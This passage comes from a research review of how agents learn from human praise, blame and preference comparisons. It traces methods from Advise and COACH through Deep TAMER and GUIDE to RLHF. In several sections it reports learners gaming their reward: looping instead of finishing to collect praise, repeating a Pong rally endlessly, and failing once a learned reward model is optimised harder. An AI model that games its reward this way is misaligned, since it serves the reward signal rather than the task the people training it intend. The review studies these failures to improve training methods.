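Advise had the highest average in six of the eight cases, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It was most clearly better in Pac-Man when the labels were barely more accurate than chance. In that case, the other three methods did worse than an agent without a trainer, and Advise did about the same as that agent.

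The test could be expected to show robustness to this kind of noise, however, because the simulated trainer made independent random mistakes at a fixed rate, as the formula assumes. If a person with a misconception labels the same wrong action "right" five times, a learner that assumes a consistency of 0.8 becomes 99.9% sure that the action is right. The researchers also took 10 points off the task reward for every additional right action, so that each state had only one. They left delayed feedback to later work.

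In the conference reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer liked that the method had only one setting, $C$, and wasn't very sensitive to it. That is true of how the method handles feedback, but Bayesian Q-learning still needed tuning by hand, because its estimates tend to become overconfident early and would then outweigh the trainer's labels.

### What silence means

Like TAMER, Advise ignores a trainer's silence. But some trainers mostly reward and others mostly punish, and an algorithm that accounts for this habit can also learn from silence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Loftin and colleagues (2016) found that the habit can depend on the trainer's experience of training pets and on how the agent responds to her.

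Loftin and colleagues built a learner called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, around this idea. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe it as similar to Advise, but with extra settings for how often the trainer gives explicit praise and blame. Let $\mu^+$ be her chance of staying silent after a right action and $\mu^-$ her chance of staying silent after a wrong one. A learner that starts with even odds should then conclude from a silence that

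$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\mu^+}{\mu^+ + \mu^-}$$

With some made-up habits, this gives:

| Trainer | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Probability that a silence followed a right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Responds equally to both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hardly responds | 95% | 95% | 50% |

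Silence from the first two trainers is as informative as an explicit signal from someone who is right 90% of the time, while silence from the other two gives no information.

The learner can also infer the trainer's habit. Suppose it already knows that going right is correct in cells 1 and 2, and the trainer has praised nearly every step right there. She probably praises correct steps rather than punishing wrong ones, so the learner can treat her silence after a step left from cell 3 as a sign that the step was wrong, even though she has never punished anything. Loftin and colleagues presented modelling such habits as a way to speed up learning. But if she was silent only because she had stopped to answer the phone, the learner may abandon a correct action, a mistake it would avoid if it ignored silence.

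Cederborg and colleagues (2015) later tested Advise with human teachers in Pac-Man. As Zhang and colleagues report, they told some teachers that the agent would take silence as praise and others that it would take silence as blame. These instructions changed what the teachers meant by silence, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to perform well. A designer may therefore be able to agree on the meaning of silence with the trainer beforehand, which should be easier than inferring it from her behaviour, although Sophie's trainers had shown that instructions don't always work.

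### Praise as communication

If people meant their praise as reward for an agent to maximize, they would have to avoid giving it in ways the agent could exploit. Ho and colleagues studied whether people do this in *Teaching with rewards and punishments: Reinforcement or communication?* (2015) and *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019). MacGlashan and colleagues cite the 2015 work as evidence that agents that treat human feedback as reward often fall into loops of positive feedback, as Knox and Stone's had, and that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), by Shah, Halpern and colleagues, cites the 2019 article for the finding that the feedback people give for an action isn't typically its immediate reward.

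Both habits make sense if praise is a message. Someone who says "yes, like that" three times along a path doesn't expect the listener to walk back to hear it again, and she has no reason to repeat a message the listener has understood. The message could be "this is the right action", as in Advise, or "this is better than what you did before".

### The same step after three different pasts

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two messages. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed everyone examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green cells, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants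 rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The dog wasn't really learning. For two episodes it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the alright dog's detour. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that third episode:

| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
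| Taken the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been behaving badly praised the step, while the other two groups criticized it. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of each other group ($p < 0.01$), and the other two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. If people had rated the step on its merits alone, all three groups would have given it about the same rating. The researchers call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on what it does now.

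Fatigue could explain why trainers gave fewer ratings over time, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they later criticized the same step they had praised.

### COACH: the trainer as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback is roughly an advantage, the amount by which an action is better than what the agent would usually do. In a state with three actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the middle action has an advantage of about 0.3 if the agent nearly always picks the worst, so it deserves praise. Its advantage falls to about −0.5 once the agent nearly always picks the best, and it then deserves blame. The model also accounts for trainers who stop praising an action once the agent has mastered it.

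The dog experiment only partly fits this account. Repeating the same detour is no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, yet people gave it the lowest average rating. Perhaps they expected the dog to have improved after two episodes of training, or were losing patience with a dog that ignored them. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

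Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good each situation is and calculates after every move whether it went better or worse than expected. On average, this calculation gives the advantage. COACH therefore drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback $f$ in its place. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that control the policy, the update is

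$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and the absence of feedback leaves it unchanged.

In the corridor, each cell has one number $\theta$, and the agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After a step right, the fraction in the formula equals the current probability of going left. At $\theta = 0$ with $\alpha = 1$, a single +1 for stepping right raises $\theta$ by 0.5 and the probability of going right from 50% to 62%. If the trainer stops praising the agent once it has learned, the agent keeps what it has learned.

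MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. It also converges if the feedback equals the Q-value under the current policy, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state. To give either kind of feedback, the trainer would need to know the agent's policy exactly, but in practice she has to guess it from what she has seen the agent do.

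### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. To allow for her reaction time, the program applied each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions, so that feedback could affect earlier actions. For +1 and −1, the trace lost half its strength in under half a second. For +4, losing half took nearly four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions with one press.

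The robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in less than two minutes, including a check that it worked. It learned to follow a pink ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near, and to hide from it. For the fourth behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then did the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, she used a technique from animal training. She taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder by itself.

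TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The researchers found a simple way to cause this forgetting. They used a burst of rapid +1s to teach the robot to stay still in front of the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once, it started moving. A TAMER agent predicts the number the trainer will give. If a burst of ten presses has set the estimate for staying still at 10, a single +1 lowers that estimate, perhaps below the one for moving forward. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

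A trainer who always pressed the button once wouldn't have caused this problem, and the comparison favours COACH in other ways too. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used techniques that COACH was designed to support, and TAMER had no counterpart to the long trace. The researchers described their results as qualitative and didn't score the behaviours. They had also prepared the camera image by hand so that the program reacted to the colours of the two objects. (Researchers later combined COACH with deep networks that learn from raw images.)

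Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, point out a possible weakness in the update rule. When the agent is almost certain of an action, the fraction in the formula is close to 0, so feedback on that action has little effect. If the agent in the corridor were 99% sure of going the wrong way from a cell, then with $\alpha = 1$ the trainer would have to punish that move about a hundred times before the agent was undecided. If each punishment changed $\theta$ by 1, five would be enough. Najar and colleagues did not test this. MacGlashan and colleagues used a version without the fraction on the robot because it let the trainer convey their wishes faster, but their convergence argument is for the version with the fraction.

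### Three kinds of feedback, four learners

A designer can't know in advance how a trainer will use the feedback buttons. Shah and colleagues therefore compared how Q-learning, TAMER, COACH with its trace, and their own COACH variant, E-COACH, handle three kinds of feedback: the immediate task reward, a label of 1 for the trainer's intended action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. E-COACH multiplies each signal by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began, and its trace doesn't decay.

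| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Finds the best policy | Fails | May settle on a worse policy | Converges |
| Right or wrong | Finds the trainer's policy | Works if it explores enough | May settle on a worse policy | Converges |
| Advantage | Worked in a test, no proof | Had difficulty in a test | Should converge | Converges |

TAMER fails with immediate rewards because it does not consider future rewards and relies on the trainer's feedback to account for them. COACH with a trace gives later rewards too much weight because it has no discount factor. In Shah and colleagues' example, one path gives rewards of 4 and then 10, while the other gives 10 and then 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second path has the higher return, 10 compared with 9, but COACH would add up the undiscounted rewards and choose the first.

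The tests used a grid of 100 cells, simulated feedback after every step, and 150 episodes per agent. They were meant to illustrate the proofs. A person is unlikely to give that much feedback. Shah and colleagues also mention other experiments in which TAMER did well with advantage feedback, so the table's entry for that combination isn't settled.

The "right or wrong" row is too optimistic for tasks that end. The proof adds up the trainer's 1s over an endless run, where the agent earns the most by always doing what she wants. In the corridor, the 1s stop when the agent reaches the goal. From cell 4, finishing is worth 1, but with a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + …, or about 4.7. Q-learning and E-COACH are both designed to maximise this sum, so the best policy for them is to loop. Knox and Stone's remedy, treating the task as never ending, would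 work here too.

The original COACH's trace can reintroduce the same problem. It passes each comment back to earlier moves, so a move gets credit for all the praise that follows it, much as in a learner that adds up rewards. This does no harm if the feedback is an advantage, because later advantages average out to zero. But if a trainer keeps praising moves that are merely correct, the later feedback averages above zero and inflates the credit given to earlier moves.

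### Where each interpretation fails

These methods make different predictions about how people will rate the same action as the agent changes:

| Interpretation of feedback | Predicted ratings of the detour after a bad, an alright and a good past | When it misleads the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to add up (Cobot, Sophie) | All the same | Praise outweighs blame, so the agent can gain by not finishing |
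| Long-term value of the action (TAMER) | All the same | The trainer gives weaker praise for an action the agent has mastered |
| Right or wrong (Advise, SABL) | All the same | The trainer praises a step as an improvement and later wants something better |
| Advantage (COACH) | Praise, nothing, blame | The trainer judges by a fixed standard and the learner uses a trace |

The dog experiment contradicts the first three rows, but the practical effect varies. An Advise agent that has received ten "right" labels for the detour needs ten "wrong" labels to become undecided about it, so it can recover, but slowly. A reward maximiser in a loop may get worse the more praise it receives. Advise, unlike COACH, models the trainer's mistakes, and SABL is the only one of these methods that learns from silence.

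Later reviewers have disagreed about how to classify the methods. Zhang and colleagues grouped Advise with methods that treat feedback as reward, although Griffith and colleagues had rejected that description. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies TAMER as replacing the task reward, and Advise and COACH as guidance that leaves the reward alone and acts on the policy or its gradient. Of the three, he credits only COACH with a formal guarantee, that of local convergence. This guarantee depends on the trainer giving the right kind of feedback. He calls his scheme an analytical synthesis and says his review wasn't systematic, but the scheme reflects how the algorithms work more accurately than Zhang and colleagues' grouping does.

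Zhang and colleagues suggest that a learner could infer which kind of feedback its trainer gives and adapt to it. SABL already infers what a trainer means when she gives no feedback, but inferring more about her would require more feedback from her.

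## From small problems to deep networks, 2017 to 2026

Most preference researchers had tried to use only a few dozen answers from the trainer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind made each answer so quick that people could give thousands. They wanted people to guide deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from raw images or joint positions and may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could comment on. So people judged a small sample of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learned to predict their judgements, and its predictions served as the reward for the rest.

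### Two-second clips and a learned reward

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
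3. The reward model, a network that gives every moment a number, learns to predict her answers.

To predict which of two clips a person will prefer, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and puts the difference between the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. When the person chooses a clip, training raises the predicted reward of every moment in it and lowers the predicted reward of every moment in the other. One choice doesn't show which moment the person liked, but moments that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high predicted rewards.

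The formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is large, although a person can press the wrong key at any time. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted error rate at 5% or more even for obvious choices. Under the French group's threshold model, one such mistake could permanently rule out the right utility function.

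Because both clips are equally long, the answers don't show whether every predicted reward is too high by the same amount. In a task that ends, such an excess could cause the loops that Knox and Stone had found. Christiano and colleagues replaced endings that depended on the agent's behaviour with penalties, because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. The change also deals with the loops, in much the way Knox and Stone had recommended.

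### People compared with simulated trainers

The trainers were mostly contractors who didn't know the tasks or the algorithm. They made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers.

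With 700 comparisons, the robotics agents nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as a simulated trainer's to equally efficient. In the Atari games, they usually did about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. Three tasks stood out:

| Task | Result with human answers | The researchers' explanation |
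|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Clearly better than with simulated answers | People preferred clips in which the robot stood upright |
| Enduro, a racing game | Better than an agent that learned from the true reward with a similar algorithm | People rewarded any progress towards passing a car |
| Qbert, a game of jumping between blocks | The agent never got past the first level | Short clips of this game are confusing |

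The Ant result is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because the contractors' instructions made standing upright the first priority. A simulated trainer with the same rule might have done as well. Each result with human answers also comes from a single run, while those with the simulated trainer are averages of three or five runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

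The researchers then taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function, making the comparisons themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800. In Enduro, a car learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. At those prices, researchers had much less reason to keep the number of questions to a minimum.

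### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or replaced, using a simulated trainer throughout. In one test, the trainer gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips. Total rewards contain more information in theory, but on the robotics tasks the agents learned much better from comparisons. The researchers thought the rewards varied too much in size for the network to predict them easily. In the Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. They also reported that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, but gave no measurements.

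In another test, the trainer answered questions only at the beginning, so the reward model was not trained on the situations that the agent reached later. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. If the trainer keeps answering as the agent learns, she can correct such behaviour when it appears.

To choose its questions, the program trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and selected the clips on which they disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than selecting clips at random.

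Much of the design was not new, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that they followed "the same basic approach" as APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, which also learned a utility function from comparisons and then optimised it. Their use of short clips closely followed work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and their method of choosing questions resembled 2014 work by Daniel and colleagues.

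They mainly added scale. Neural networks replaced weighted sums of prepared features, and learning continued while the answers came in. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group had in its experiments, using less than ten times as much human time. They also dropped Wilson and colleagues' requirement that both clips start in the same state. It helped that they told contractors on the Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

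### Deep TAMER and fifteen minutes of bowling

The same year, Warnell and colleagues introduced Deep TAMER, which used a deep network to learn from live praise and blame. They tested it on Atari Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The agent saw the last two screens, a total of 51,200 numbers. A few hundred key presses of feedback can't teach a network to interpret that many numbers from scratch, so Deep TAMER used two techniques to get more out of the feedback.

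The first is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. One compresses the screens into 100 numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct the screens from them. The researchers trained the pair on screens from random play, which needed no human trainer, and kept only the compressing network. The part that learns from the trainer is small, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions.

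The second is a store of past feedback, which let Deep TAMER learn many times from a signal that TAMER would have used once. Trainers responded about once every 25 time steps. The program learned from each signal immediately, and every ten steps it also learned from a random selection of earlier ones.

The agent applied each signal to whatever it had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The long window suited bowling, because trainers often waited to see how many pins fell. Agents did worse when the researchers tried the gamma distribution Knox and Stone had suggested, which favours short delays.

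Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained a new Deep TAMER agent for 15. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score was higher than their trainers', and by the end it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which learned nothing useful from the screens. Two standard deep reinforcement learners also failed in 15 minutes, and according to Warnell and colleagues such methods still fail after 50 to 100 million steps. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for this game, which learned from human demonstrations.

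This is good evidence that people can teach an agent to do something better than they can do it themselves. But the researchers tested only one game, and it suits the method. A trainer can see within seconds whether a throw was good, and the agent needs only a few well-timed actions per throw.

Warnell and colleagues contrasted their method, Deep TAMER, with that of Christiano and colleagues, which needed about 10 million steps in a simulator while people answered questions. Deep TAMER needed thousands of steps and ran on an ordinary laptop, but a trainer had to watch the whole time.

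### Deep COACH gets unstuck

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did something similar for COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, also uses an autoencoder and a store of past feedback. In Minecraft, an agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals per task.

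The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no feedback could change this. The reason may be that its updates become very small when the agent is almost certain which action to take. Deep COACH adds a strong incentive to keep the probabilities of all actions close together, so a few feedback signals can change which action is most probable. It then always takes the most probable action, so the trainer doesn't have to judge random moves.

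Two of the researchers were the only trainers. They explicitly left open whether people who didn't know the algorithm could train the agent as well.

### Fifty people with a mouse

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 50 people who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm. While watching the agent, people moved a mouse over a scale from bad to good instead of pressing keys, so the agent received a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The program shifted this feedback back in time, by two seconds for bowling and one second for two maze games, and added it to the task reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the feedback so that it could take over when the person left after 10 minutes.

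In the mazes, where agents had to find a treasure or catch an opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learner without a human trainer. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it was also up to 40 percentage points higher than an updated Deep TAMER's. The comparison with Deep TAMER is uneven because GUIDE's agents also received the task reward, while Deep TAMER's learned only from the trainer.

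In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In this version of the game, the agent made one decision per roll and received a reward immediately afterwards, so it could learn without human help. Much of Deep TAMER's earlier advantage over unaided learners may therefore have come from how the original game arranges decisions and rewards.

The 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation also trained better agents. Averaging over trainers again hid large differences between them.

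Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings of the same 50 people and found that these trainers often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. One likely reason is that trainers expect more as the agent improves, as people did with MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog. If a trainer rates a move 0.6 early on and −0.2 later, a network that predicts her ratings learns a value between the two.

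Pref-GUIDE therefore turns ratings into comparisons, but only between moments close together. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The pairs aren't independent, since one careless movement of the mouse affects nine of them. But the method no longer requires a trainer to rate by the same standard in the tenth minute as in the first.

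After the people had left, agents continued to learn from the resulting reward models. With the 15 best-scoring trainers, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each comparison, which gave the best results in every condition. In both mazes, voting also beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. However, a person training a robot at home won't have other people's reward models to combine with her own. The study also used old recordings, so it didn't test how people would respond to the improved agents.

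Some recent work tries to do without deliberate feedback. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a program uses a person's brain waves to estimate the probability that she has just seen a robot make a mistake, and this estimate serves as a reward. Agents learned best when this reward had a high weight of 0.7, and improved only slowly at 0.1. The researchers warned that the best weight may depend on how reliably the program interprets the brain waves.

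### Ratings, pairs and groups

Pref-GUIDE collects numbers and learns from their order. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) do the same with ratings of whole runs, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They argue that people can't use a comparison to say that both runs were bad. Their program takes one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The mean squared error is then $(1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2)/3$, or about 0.67. This calculation doesn't require a measure of how much better "good" is than "neutral".

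In a user study by Kharyal and colleagues, people rated runs of two simulated robots and reported little mental effort, but differed considerably in how they rated. Kharyal and colleagues' method did better than an earlier one that also learned from ratings. They also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less tiring than comparing and did it more successfully. That conflicts with Christiano and colleagues' impression that comparisons are easier. Both could be right, since sorting whole runs into three classes requires much less precision than scoring a two-second clip.

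Showing people more than two runs at once may also save time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes using a tool for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes using a standard tool for comparing pairs. The group tool led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would do better in at least seven sessions about 17% of the time by chance.

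Comparisons also have theoretical support. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they can rule out more possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections of the agent's runs can. A demonstration from cell 1 of the corridor shows only that this run is at least as good as others from cell 1, whereas a comparison can also rank it against a run from cell 4. The proof covers what comparisons can reveal in principle and doesn't address how many a person would have to make.

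### Do people answer as the model assumes?

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, called its partial return. Suppose every move in the corridor earns a reward of −1 and the agent starts in cell 2. In one clip it goes right twice, and in the other it goes left twice, reaching cell 1 on the first move and staying there on the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time, although almost anyone would prefer the clip where the agent goes right.

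Another option is to measure *regret*, which is how much the agent loses by not acting in the best way. The moves right have no regret. The first move left has a regret of 2, because the agent has wasted a move and must make another to get back, and the second move left has a regret of 1. With a total regret of 3, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 95% of the time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that regret fitted people's answers better than partial return in a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. Most researchers still assume partial return, as *SP3O* (2026) notes, partly because it is simpler to learn from. Using regret also assumes that the person knows the best way to act.

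Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, or taught people to judge by one of them, the answers followed the chosen model closely. The display requires a known reward function, so it couldn't help with a new task. Teaching could, but for one of the models it no longer worked when people had to apply what they had learned there, perhaps because this was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only for some models and settings.

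The 2017 instructions may already have had a similar effect. They told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, which is close to telling them to use partial return. How well a preference model fits people therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked them to do.

People may also disagree with the task reward. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's return displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy, whereas a simulated trainer would have chosen the clip with the higher return.

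Accurate human answers don't guarantee a good reward model. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), two of the researchers compared clips of a robot arm, and their answers agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. A program then searched for the movements with the highest predicted reward. With 300 answers from one researcher and a weak search, the arm opened a drawer in all 20 attempts. With a stronger search, it failed in all 20, pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. In another task, human answers gave better results than simulated ones. An agent that optimises a reward model seeks the highest predicted rewards, and a few large errors there can matter more than accuracy on ordinary clips.

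Choosing questions well has also proved harder with people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a test with comparisons from many online workers. None of the methods fitted the answers well, and none did better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. The researchers suspected that the workers' preferences differed. If so, a program that assumes a single trainer may keep asking about a disagreement that more answers can't resolve.

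### What language-model training kept

Companies that tune language models with RLHF still collect comparisons, now between responses to the same prompt, and still use a learned model of people's judgement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach as still using a fixed number for how reliable people are, and proposes letting that number vary with the context, as the French group's threshold did. The companies no longer have a trainer watch the agent act, so they don't need to match each key press to something that happened a second earlier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most of this training treats a response as a single decision. Partial return and regret then lead to the same predictions, but the predictions could differ again if companies train models on long conversations or tasks with many steps.

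RLHF is better described as a descendant of preference-based learning than of TAMER, which in 2008 already learned a model of a person's judgement and let the agent act on it. Christiano and colleagues credit preference researchers for both the basic approach of their 2017 method and its use of short clips. They acknowledge that TAMER also learned a reward function, but list it among experiments whose algorithms were less similar to theirs. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, likewise place the 2017 method among extensions of earlier preference-based learning, although Arumugam and colleagues called it "TAMER-inspired". TAMER's agents chose whichever action they predicted the trainer would like best, whereas RLHF took from the preference researchers both the comparisons and the step of optimising a learned reward over time.
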